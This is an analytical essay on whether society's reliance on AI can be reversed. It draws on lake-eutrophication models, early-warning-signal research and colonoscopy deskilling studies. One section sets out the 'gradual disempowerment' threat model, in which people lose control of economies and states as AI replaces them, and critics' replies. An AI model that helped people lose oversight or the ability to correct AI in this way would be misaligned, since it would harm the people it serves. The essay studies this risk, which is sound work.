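# Slow variables that decide whether society's reliance on AI can be reversed

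## Slow variables, thresholds and the question of reversing reliance on AI

A society's reliance on AI is reversible if people can stop using AI for a task, or change how they use it, and still do the task about as well as before. This depends partly on conditions that change over years and that few people watch, such as how many staff still know how to do the work.

Imagine an insurance office that has let an AI system assess its claims for ten years. The system starts making costly errors, so one Monday the managers switch it off to return to the old way of working. The old forms are still on the server, but the assessors who filled them in have retired or changed jobs. Newer staff have only ever approved the system's proposals, and nobody knows why the office used to treat a flooded cellar differently from a flooded kitchen. Claims pile up, and by Thursday the managers have switched the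 system back on, although it still makes the same errors.

That office is invented, and most real interruptions have been too short to show whether real offices resemble it. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at overlapping times, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI fixed a routing error in about half an hour, and some Grok services were down for three and a half hours. Most offices can wait out a morning, so finding out whether their staff could have done the work without AI would take a withdrawal test, which means taking a tool away from people who rely on it and measuring how they perform.

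### The vocabulary of slow change

The terms for this kind of problem come from resilience science, which studies how ecosystems, and the societies that depend on them, absorb shocks or fail to. Resilience here means the size of the disturbance that a system can take and still return to its former state. In *Drivers, "Slow" Variables, "Fast" Variables, Shocks, and Resilience*, the ecologist Brian Walker and colleagues (2012) set out to clarify terms that their field had been using loosely. A farmer's crop illustrates these terms most clearly.

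Crop yield is a fast variable, the quantity people watch and care about from day to day or season to season. How far it falls in a dry year depends on the soil's organic matter, the decayed plant and animal remains that help soil hold water. Organic matter builds up or runs down over many years. It is a slow variable, a quantity inside the system that changes slowly and shapes how the fast variables respond to shocks. Rainfall is a driver, an influence from outside the system. It affects this year's crop and, over time, the soil, but nothing the farmer does to the soil changes the rain. A run of wet years can hide a good deal of damage to the soil by keeping harvests large.

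In the insurance office, the fast variables are claims settled per week and the error rate. The number of people who can assess a claim unaided is a slow variable. The price and ability of the AI models on the market are drivers, because one office is too small to affect them. For a whole country, whose spending helps to pay for the next models, they are partly inside the system, so what counts as a driver depends on where one draws the boundary. As with the soil, the fast variables can look healthy for years. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, describes two AI users who behave identically today. One has just adopted the tool and keeps the expertise of years of practice, while the other has lost it. The difference would show only in their work without AI.

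A threshold is the level of a slow variable or a driver beyond which the system moves to a different lasting state. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Principle 3 Manage slow variables and feedbacks*, different feedbacks then come to dominate and can trap the system in its new state. A feedback is a loop in which a change causes further change. On the farm, rain runs off poor soil, so fewer plants grow and less organic matter returns to the soil. In the office, having fewer experts means fewer newcomers can be taught, so more of the work goes to the AI, which leads to even fewer newcomers learning.

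Such loops can produce hysteresis, where returning the cause to its old level does not undo the effect. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the office keeps its expertise as long as the AI handles less than 80% of claims and loses it above that. Cutting the AI's share back to 75% would restore the expertise if there were no hysteresis, but with hysteresis, too few experts would remain to teach others using the quarter of claims that people handle. The office might have to cut the AI's share to 30% or bring in teachers from elsewhere. The textbook example of hysteresis is a lake that fertiliser has turned murky, and several mathematical models of AI adoption, including Lambiotte's, contain the same kind of loop.

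Slow recovery is easy to mistake for hysteresis. If a skill takes five years to return once people start practising again, the delay may be disastrous for a hospital, but the skill does return. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), a theoretical paper, explicitly distinguishes the two. In its model, capacity that has dropped too low keeps falling even after AI use returns to zero, and recovers through a separate rebuilding effort, such as apprenticeship, protected practice or retraining. Performance that is still poor a month after AI is withdrawn could therefore reflect either slow recovery or hysteresis.

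### Could society as a whole pass such a threshold?

The broadest argument that it could is the thesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people could lose influence over society step by step, without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces their participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies, cultures and states serve human beings tolerably well, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and they also steer them simply by being needed. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend, and in the United States labour's share of national output has stayed around 60% for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments that depend less on their citizens, such as those that live on oil revenue,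 can more easily ignore them.

Next, if AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, firms and governments stop depending on them, and both kinds of steering weaken. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. The damage spreads because economic power brings political influence, which then reshapes the economy. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps not even enough to survive. The argument does not depend on AI systems scheming or on a sudden jump in what AI can do.

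Several of these steps make reliance on AI harder to reverse. In what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment", firms and individuals stop investing in a human skill once they expect AI to take it over, so the slow variable can start falling before the fast ones move. A firm or country that then turns back alone and keeps people in charge loses ground to those that do not. Correcting mistakes also becomes harder, because reviewing the decisions of an AI-run bureaucracy may itself take AI, and a state with automated security forces is less vulnerable to protest. In the past, regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they depended on people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think that even this limit could disappear.

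They call the possible result "effectively irreversible", though they believe intervention is still possible. They do not say where the point of no return lies, and they list the thresholds among the open research questions. Their case for irreversibility therefore rests on reasoning about incentives, and a reader who doubts one step has no measurements to rely on instead.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only feedback that makes matters worse and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that conflict and collective action have redirected technologies before and could make this course branch or reverse. This is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, regulation and redistribution, and give reasons why each might fail. For instance, if the state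 supports citizens whose work AI has replaced, those citizens come to depend on the state. But reasons why a check might fail don't show that it will, so Jedlička's objection stands on that point. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that handing even many decisions to AI does not amount to permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, something to replace the AI with, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. This is a useful standard because it requires anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment to explain how people would lose these.

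Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) answer differently in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change limits how fast society transforms more than the speed of AI progress does. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. In medicine, their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, and the useful question is how to make testing faster and more efficient. They see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks and something society can build. Two of the three had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's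 *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that in safety-critical fields the spread of AI lags decades behind its invention.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace, societies have time to notice an eroding slow variable and act, but only if somebody is measuring it. People can also stop investing in a skill before AI replaces it. A medical student who expects AI to read X-rays may choose another speciality years before any hospital changes its practice. The bottlenecks that slow adoption also consist largely of people who know the work and are in a position to say no, such as regulators, senior professionals and trial supervisors. If reliance on AI reduced their numbers or their knowledge, these checks would weaken as adoption sped up. Kapoor and colleagues could accept much of this, since they want institutions reformed and do not expect them to hold up otherwise. They mainly disagree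 with Kulveit and colleagues about whether institutions can renew themselves faster than AI weakens them, which no general argument can settle.

### Four candidates

The Stockholm Resilience Centre warns that a system's key slow variables are often hard to identify in practice. For reliance on AI, four candidates are plausible enough to check against the evidence.

Unaided expertise, people's ability to do the work without AI, lets an organisation keep running with the AI off and lets someone notice the AI's mistakes. Expertise takes years to train and, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, people can't copy it from one person to another as they can copy a program. It can shrink through deskilling, when people lose a skill because a tool now does the work, or through never-skilling, when people never acquire the skill because a tool did the work during their training. Never-skilling is the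 slower of the two across a profession, because older workers still have the skill and hide the gap until they retire. Either can go unnoticed while the tool keeps working.

Institutional memory is what an organisation knows, through its people, records and routines, about how and why it does things. With it, the insurance office would have known about the cellar. Part of it is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and cannot fully write down, so even a complete archive does not guarantee that the memory survives. The loss is gradual because people leave a few at a time and the files remain readable long after the last person who understood them has gone.

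Trust is less clearly a slow variable, because a scandal can wreck it in weeks. It presumably returns slowly, though, because people revise their opinion of an institution through repeated dealings with it, and those who have been hurt may avoid those dealings. States depend on trust for ordinary business. Kulveit and colleagues note that even collecting taxes relies on widespread voluntary compliance. Reversing reliance on AI depends on trust too, since a benefits office that withdraws a faulty system needs claimants to come forward and to believe that the human decisions replacing it are fair.

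Another slow variable is independent oversight, which means checking by people who have the access, expertise and freedom to contradict those they check. It lets a society learn that something has gone wrong before the failure is obvious, without relying on the party with the most to lose by admitting it. Building it takes legislation, budgets and inspectors who understand the technology but don't owe their careers to its makers. It can also decay unnoticed, because an inspectorate may keep its name and legal powers while its staff come to rely on tests run by the companies they inspect. The decay becomes visible only when the staff need to disagree with those companies.

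The four variables are linked. Oversight draws on unaided expertise, which is passed on partly through institutional memory. Researchers have begun to suggest ways to track such conditions. For example, *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how well a country could cope with and adapt to AI-related risks.

### Cannot, too costly, or unwilling

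There are three quite different explanations for why an organisation keeps using an AI system it has reason to drop, and "irreversible" may be the wrong word for its reliance.

People may be unable to go back because they have lost the ability to do the work themselves. This happened in the insurance office, and thresholds and hysteresis apply most directly to this kind of case. But whether people are unable to go back always depends on how much time they have. An office that cannot process claims unaided this week might manage it after two years of training, provided that someone can still teach the work.

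People might also be able to stop relying on AI but find the burden of doing so too great to accept. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study of AI in American power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure, urges operators to build in safeguards now, before reversing course becomes prohibitively costly. Lambiotte treats lost skill as one such burden. Economists have long known that switching costs can lock people in to a product, but here users face those costs when they leave AI rather than when they adopt it, and the costs grow the longer they have used it.

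Finally, the people with the power to reverse reliance on AI may not want to. Managers may like the lower wage bill, or a minister may fear seeming old-fashioned. Under competition, the cost of reversing can itself make them unwilling. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a point where rebuilding human capacity is still physically possible, but no institution would find it rational because it would take large, sustained investment in competition with AI systems that already perform well.

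Each explanation calls for its own evidence and its own remedy. A withdrawal test can reveal inability, but it cannot detect unwillingness in a ministry that could manage without its AI and prefers not to. Training programmes don't address unwillingness, and a change of government cannot replace a missing generation of engineers. Inability and unwillingness can also turn into one another. If the managers of a capable office refuse for fifteen years to go back to working without AI, the capable staff retire and the office loses the ability to go back, even though nobody decided that it should.

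### Which losses matter

One objection to worrying about lost skills is that people constantly lose skills to tools and are mostly better off. Few adults do long division by hand, for example. Lambiotte cites research that links habitual use of satellite navigation to a decline in spatial memory, even among expert drivers, yet road transport still works. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the calculator took over arithmetic but left people to understand when and how to apply it, whereas AI can increasingly do that too. This explains why AI might cause more or deeper losses of skill, but not which of those losses matter.

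A workable test is that losing a skill matters for reversal if people need it to run a function without AI, judge the AI's work, or teach successors. The same skill can pass this test in one job and fail it in another. A commuter who cannot read a map will arrive late when the phone dies, but a mountain rescue team that cannot read one will be unable to work whenever the signal goes. Mental arithmetic hardly matters to a shopper, but an auditor without a feel for whether a total is roughly right will approve a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten.

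Not everyone needs to keep the skill, either. The insurance office could have let most of its staff lose it if a few people had kept assessing claims by hand and training others. How many people it needed depends on how quickly it would have to take the work back and how long it takes to train someone new. The criterion also leaves open which functions a society should be able to run without AI. Water supply is clearly one of them and restaurant recommendations are clearly not, but people will disagree about many functions in between, for reasons that have little to do with skill.

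## Lakes: how a slow variable was measured and a coming shift detected

Shallow lakes are among the best-studied systems with a threshold. Ecologists have measured the slow variable that moves a lake towards its threshold, written an equation for the shift, and altered a whole lake's food web to test whether they could detect a shift in advance. This work shows fairly precisely what "irreversible" can mean and how much warning people can hope for, using a slow variable that is easier to measure than expertise or trust.

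### Phosphorus in the water and in the mud

In a clear shallow lake, sunlight reaches the bottom and plants grow there. Phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in the water, stay scarce because they are short of phosphorus and because water fleas eat them. Sewage and fertiliser bring in more phosphorus. As Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw explain in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes* (2000), the algae then multiply and cloud the water until the bottom plants die for lack of light. The water fleas disappear with the plants, so fewer animals eat the algae.

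Much of the phosphorus sinks into the mud, where it does little harm at first. But decaying algae use up the oxygen near the bottom, and mud without oxygen releases its phosphorus back into the water, which feeds more algae. The inflow of phosphorus is the driver, the phosphorus in the mud is the slow variable, and the state of the water is the fast variable that anglers and bathers notice.

Ely, Minnesota, a town of about 5,000 people, had been discharging its waste water into Shagawa Lake since the late 1800s. In 1973 a new treatment plant cut the phosphorus entering the lake from outside by 80%. According to the Resilience Alliance's *Lake eutrophication, Shagawa Lake, Minnesota, USA*, the water was still short of oxygen in 1981 because the mud kept supplying phosphorus. Other places have even larger stores of phosphorus. In UW–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for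 a millennium* (2005), the lake ecologist Stephen Carpenter estimates that lakes people enriched within 60 years may need a thousand years to recover, mainly because the surrounding farmland holds so much phosphorus. Bennett, a student of Carpenter's at UW–Madison, calculated that the soil around Lake Mendota in Wisconsin would take more than 260 years to return to its 1974 phosphorus level, even if all over-fertilising stopped at once. These figures alone show only that recovery is slow, and a model is needed to distinguish slow recovery from hysteresis.

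### One equation, three kinds of lake

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, provided one that ecologists and economists still use. In the scaled form of Mäler and colleagues it reads:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the phosphorus in the water and its algae, and dx/dt is the rate at which it changes. Phosphorus enters from outside at rate a and leaves at rate bx, either by sinking to the bottom or by flowing out through the outlet. The last term is the rate at which the mud releases phosphorus. It is almost zero in clear water, climbs steeply as x rises, reaches half its maximum at x = 1 and then levels off towards 1. The units are relative, so an inflow of 0.07 is 7% of the mud's maximum release rate.

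The lake is in equilibrium when inflow and release together equal the loss. Whether it has one equilibrium or several depends on b.

Suppose b is 0.7. Each extra unit of phosphorus in the water then raises the release by at most about 0.65 and the loss by 0.7, so any surplus drains away. The lake has exactly one resting level for each inflow: x is about 0.2 at an inflow of 0.10, 0.5 at 0.15 and 1.0 at 0.20. The water gets worse quickly as the inflow rises, but the lake is reversible, because if a manager cuts the inflow from 0.20 back to 0.10, x returns to about 0.2.

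With b at 0.52, the lake is hysteretic, and the manager has a harder time reversing the change. As the inflow rises slowly from zero, x increases gradually to 0.31. At an inflow of about 0.074, the low resting level disappears and x climbs to about 1.44. Cutting the inflow to 0.07, at which the lake had previously stayed clear, lowers x only to 1.42. The water clears when the inflow falls below about 0.020, roughly a quarter of the level at which it turned, and x then drops from 0.96 to 0.04. After that, the lake can again stay clear at an inflow of 0.07.

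If b is 0.48, the lake turns green at an inflow of about 0.062 and stays green even if the inflow is cut to zero, because the mud's release alone balances the loss at x = 1.33. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock call such a lake irreversible, meaning that cutting the inflow cannot restore it. Other measures might, such as releasing certain fish to raise b, which Mäler and colleagues mention. In the equation, removing enough phosphorus from the water to push x below 0.75 would also work if the inflow stayed at zero, because the loss would then exceed the release until the water was clear.

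Every lake is reversible if b is above 0.65, and a lake that has turned green stays green if b is 0.5 or lower. A lake can also move gradually across these boundaries, because b is the speed of the loss relative to the most that the mud can release. *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (2021) sets out a fuller version of the model, in which the release grows with the phosphorus stored in the mud. If that store grew by 46%, b would fall from 0.7 to 0.48. With a small, steady inflow, the phosphorus in the water, x, would be about 0.03 both before and after the change. Someone who sampled only the water could not tell the reversible lake from the irreversible one, just as Lambiotte's two AI users can't be told apart while both have the tool. The mud is also slow to empty. In *Time scale of resilience loss*, phosphorus settles out of the water at a rate of 0.7 a year, but permanent burial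 removes it from the active mud at only 0.001 a year.

It is less clear how many real lakes have such a threshold. Mäler and colleagues note that estimates of the model's constants differ considerably between lakes. Capon (2015) asks researchers to consider whether the changes they observe are movements along a continuum rather than shifts between separate states. Schindler (2012), in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, calls cutting the nutrient inflow the only method with proven success, but complains that managers overlook hysteresis during recovery. Eight years of waiting was not enough to show whether Shagawa Lake is hysteretic or only slow to recover.

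The Shagawa entry is in a database that Walker and Meyers (2004) began in *Thresholds in Ecological and Social–Ecological Systems* to compare such claims. They describe each case under 24 headings, including whether anyone has demonstrated the shift or only proposed it, which variables are fast and slow, and whether the shift is reversible. The literature they drew on had more conceptual models than measurements, and few studies had stated a threshold before testing it. They left out purely social systems, which would include an office that has lost its experts, so the database doesn't show how often such losses are permanent.

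### Why recovery slows near a threshold

Because the constants are so uncertain, researchers have looked for a way to detect an approaching threshold without an equation. The leading candidate is critical slowing down, in which a lake takes longer to recover from small shocks as it nears the threshold. Every lake receives such shocks, such as a storm or a cold week. The speed of recovery depends on how much faster the loss of phosphorus grows than its release when a little is added. This difference shrinks as the lake approaches the threshold and is zero when the lake reaches it.

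The effect on measurements follows from this, as *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) sets out. If a shock fades slowly, today's reading still contains most of yesterday's shock, so successive readings resemble one another more. Statisticians call this resemblance autocorrelation. Shocks also pile up before they have faded, so the readings spread more widely and their variance rises. For the lake with b = 0.52, with one small random shock per unit of time, the equation gives these values:

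| Inflow a | Recovery rate | Time for half a shock to fade | Autocorrelation | Variance, as a multiple of the shocks' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.44 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 1.7 |
| 0.06 | 0.20 | 3.4 | 0.82 | 3.0 |
| 0.073 | 0.035 | 20 | 0.97 | 15 |

At an inflow of 0.073 the lake is about to shift, yet x is only 0.28 and the water is still fairly clear. Most of the rise in the fading time and the variance also comes late, between 0.06 and 0.073, so a manager who reads the signal correctly may have little room left before the shift.

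### The experiment at Peter Lake

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tested the idea on a whole lake. Peter Lake and Paul Lake lie side by side in Michigan, separated by an earthen dike. Small plankton-eating fish dominated Peter Lake, while largemouth bass, which eat small fish, dominated Paul Lake. The researchers set out to shift Peter Lake slowly into the same state as Paul Lake, which they left alone as the control. This shift was in the food web and was not caused by phosphorus, but the theory predicts the same signals.

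Peter Lake held 39 adult bass at the start. The team added 12 in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and another 15 in July 2009. The bass then bred, and by late August 2009 the lake contained about 1,280 young. The small fish crowded together or hid near the shore, and their numbers fell. Larger water fleas became more common, and the quantities of plankton began to fluctuate.

Every day in summer, the team measured chlorophyll, the green pigment that shows how much algae the water contains, and floating sensors recorded it every five minutes. For each day, the researchers used the daily readings from the preceding 28 days to calculate variance and the speed of recovery, using only data that a manager would have had on that date. In Peter Lake, the variance was high for most of 2009, and the recovery rate was close to zero for much of July 2009. Peter Lake did not come to resemble Paul Lake until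 about mid-August 2010, so the warning came more than a year before the shift ended. Paul Lake had the same weather but showed no such signal.

That lead time is easy to overestimate because the team counted it back from the completion of the shift. By July 2009 the reorganisation was already under way, and the experiment could not show whether removing the bass then would have saved the old food web. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this and call reversibility a key question for later experiments. They also worked in nearly ideal conditions, because they changed the lake slowly, sampled it often and had a twin lake for comparison. In UW–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter says that such a warning system needs intense and continuous monitoring, which may not be practical everywhere.

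### False alarms and silent collapses

Most evidence for the signals comes from studies in which researchers pick a past collapse and look for warnings in the data that preceded it. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argue in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* that this procedure makes the signals look more reliable than they are. They simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size, under constant conditions, so that no threshold was approaching. Even so, 266 of the simulated populations died out by chance. In the data just before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation often rose far more than in identical populations that survived. To fall below that size by chance, a population must shrink several times in quick succession. This raises autocorrelation because each reading resembles the one before it, and raises variance because the readings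 spread widely.

The fallacy's name comes from a 1968 California criminal case, in which an expert testified that a random person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching the culprit's description. In a city of millions, several innocent people might still match. Chance collapses are similarly rare, but someone who searches the record for collapses will find them. Boettiger and Hastings argue that the collapse of these populations doesn't prove the warning right, because at the moment of the forecast they were still likely to recover.

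This criticism does not apply to Peter Lake, because the researchers chose the lake before anything had happened to it. Boettiger and Hastings exempt such experiments. They also fitted a more demanding model that tests for the pattern of an approaching threshold. It raised no false alarms in the 266 cases, though they do not consider it immune to them.

Stricter criteria, however, can miss real shifts. In the experiment reported in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a sensitive alarm went off up to 16 days before the threshold but had a false-positive rate above 50%. A stricter alarm had a false-positive rate of about 10% but caught at most 65% of the true cases. Which setting is better depends on how harmful a needless intervention would be compared with a collapse, and on how quickly the system responds. Contamin and Ellison (2009) found that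 a lake's inertia, or slowness to respond, is a key factor in whether a warning leaves time to prevent the shift.

Some collapses give no usable signal at any setting. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) showed this in fairly simple ecological models in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*. A system with several parts may slow down in only one combination of them, so an observer who measures something else sees nothing unusual. According to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), the signals in such systems may also emerge only very close to the threshold. False alarms can be just as systematic. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) identify whole classes of systems that always show the signals and never shift. For lakes themselves, O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) reached the conclusion stated in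 their title, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

### Neolithic farmers, stock markets and honeybees

Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016) looked for the signals in human societies. As farming spread across Europe in the Neolithic, the late Stone Age, many regional populations grew and then shrank sharply. The team estimated population from a catalogue of radiocarbon dates, since more people leave more datable remains (University of Maryland, *New Research By Sean Downey and Randall Haas Uncovers Warning Signs*). In the Paris basin, according to IFLScience's *Warning signs detected for collapse of ancient populations*, signals appeared about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago, and the population crashed 6,225 years ago. The first signal came 575 years before the crash and the second 75 years before, so they would have been little help in deciding when to act.

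The researchers had started from known collapses, which Boettiger and Hastings warn against. But they also looked for signals first and then predicted which communities would collapse. *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016) reports that the signals proved remarkably accurate. This is a better test, but according to *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*, most regions declined within a few hundred years of their boom, so a forecaster who predicted collapse every time would also look accurate. Regions that showed no signal and survived would be the convincing cases, and there cannot have been many of those. The population curves are also uncertain, because faulty calibration of radiocarbon dates can create artificial peaks and troughs, as EARTH Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* points out.

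Stock market records are more complete and include years without a crash. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* found that variability rose before every known crash it covered, but also rose strongly on seven occasions when no crash followed. The theory requires markets to recover more slowly from disturbances before a crash. They did not, so the rising variability must have had some other cause. A human institution in trouble therefore may not behave like a lake near its threshold.

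The most thorough recent assessment of early warning signals concerns honeybees. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) separate three questions that earlier work often treated as one: whether the system can have the kind of threshold that produces the signals, whether anyone can detect the signals in realistically available data, and whether the signals distinguish systems that will collapse from those that won't.

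Bee colonies pass the first test, at least in the models, because the healthy colony size shrinks to zero as more foraging bees die, and recovery slows on the way. Detection is harder. In simulations, all the indicators became statistically significant with 10,000 days of data, or more than 27 years, but a beekeeper might have one year. The real hives failed the last test. Their temperature records contained trends that looked like critical slowing down, but these barely separated the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature was a slightly better predictor, though still a modest one.

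*Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment* reports a similar result for collapsing animal populations. The populations' variability diverged from that of the controls only about one generation before the collapse, while the animals' behaviour changed about twice as far in advance. In both this experiment and the hives, observers learned at least as much from the animals' condition as from statistics on fluctuations. The equivalent for a lake is sampling the mud, because its phosphorus helps determine whether green water will clear again.

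## Colonoscopy: do doctors lose skill after working with AI?

The direct way to measure unaided expertise is to watch people work with the AI switched off, but employers rarely have a reason to do that. Colonoscopy is an exception because many clinics already record how often each doctor finds abnormal growths, and some have used AI only on certain days.

### Counting adenomas

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly draws it back while searching the lining for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer over the years if they are not removed. Many adenomas are small, flat or hidden behind a fold. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of over 15,000 colonoscopies in which a second examination followed the first. The first examination had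 missed 26% of the adenomas.

Nobody knows how many adenomas a patient has, so clinics judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one. European and American societies set 25% as the minimum. Among 136 doctors in one large study, the rate ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Patients of doctors in the top fifth had a 48% lower risk of a cancer appearing before their next examination than patients of doctors in the bottom fifth, and each extra percentage point in the detection rate was associated with about a 3% lower risk.

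As the doctor withdraws the tube, the AI analyses the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Across 44 randomised trials, according to Spadaccini and colleagues, it raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. Most of the extra adenomas were tiny, however, and the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer cancers or deaths. The AI also marks only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to steer the camera into every corner.

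### The drop in four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the AI came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 procedures with the system in place.

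Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they started, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients examined with the AI off (22.4%). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). If the drop were real and permanent, the 3% rule would imply roughly a fifth more cancers before the next examination. But that rule comes from comparing different doctors, and may not hold when one doctor's rate changes.

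The study compares one season with the next, so anything else that changed that winter could also have lowered the rate. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics gave the freed slots to patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but patients from a waiting list may differ in other ways, and the records for more than a third of the patients didn't include the reason for the examination.

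The results with the AI switched on make it more plausible that the patients changed. In the second period, doctors using the AI found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the autumn. An earlier trial of the same device had found a relative gain of about 20%, so with the same doctors and similar patients we would expect about 34%. Either the doctors searched less thoroughly even while the AI was running, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the six-point drop overstates any decline in the doctors' skill. The fairest comparison is between AI days and other days in the same months, where the gap is only 2.9 points and could easily be chance.

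The drop was also uneven. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change too small to rule out chance. The five women therefore account for about two-thirds of the total drop. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, in which a clinic that does unusually well in one quarter, partly by luck, tends to do worse in the next. This may explain why the two clinics with the highest rates fell furthest, but not why all four fell, since bad luck in the first quarter should have been about as common as good luck.

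Neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer, fell significantly. Critics emphasize these secondary results, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes. The results are weaker evidence against a loss of skill than they seem, because adenomas per colonoscopy still fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is in line with the main result and only just short of significance. Advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they are so rare that the study could not have ruled out a fall of nearly half. A more serious problem is that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent withdrawing the tube, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

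Budzyń and his co-authors call the study "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to letters about it. That seems right, although researchers have since fitted mathematical models of skill loss to the study's two percentages.

### Three phases in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away altogether. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025, and each aimed to do at least 100 in each phase. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven were not.

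Pedersen and colleagues also used a different measure. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, judging the size by eye. This measure includes polyps that are not adenomas and leaves out the smallest adenomas.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards | Odds ratio, afterwards against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
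| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The inexperienced doctors found more with the AI, and neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept more than half of their gain mostly because three of them, who had all started with below-average rates, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's rate. After adjusting for differences between doctors, the odds ratio is 1.03, close to no change. It is not adjusted for differences between patients, who in the last phase were older and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make polyps more common and could have hidden a modest decline. These doctors were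 also still learning and would be expected to improve with practice over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, so the lack of change may conceal a loss of skill or a failure to progress.

Pedersen and colleagues did not set out to detect a loss either. They chose the number of colonoscopies expecting the AI to raise detection from 30% to 35% and the gain to persist. The intervals in the table are compatible with a drop of about five percentage points in either group, nearly as large as the Polish drop.

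### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If AI had the same effect on experienced doctors in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as that between 0.69 and 0.93 about 7% of the time. Differences in what the studies measured could also explain some of the gap. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing tiny adenomas, which would fit the steady number of advanced ones, a count that excludes adenomas smaller than 5 mm would miss most of the decline.

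The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied little on the AI. It did not improve their detection, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them disliked it and may not have used it effectively. Some doctors found its sound signal especially disturbing. Doctors who never relied on a tool should do equally well once it is gone, so testing them without it reveals little about doctors who did rely on it.

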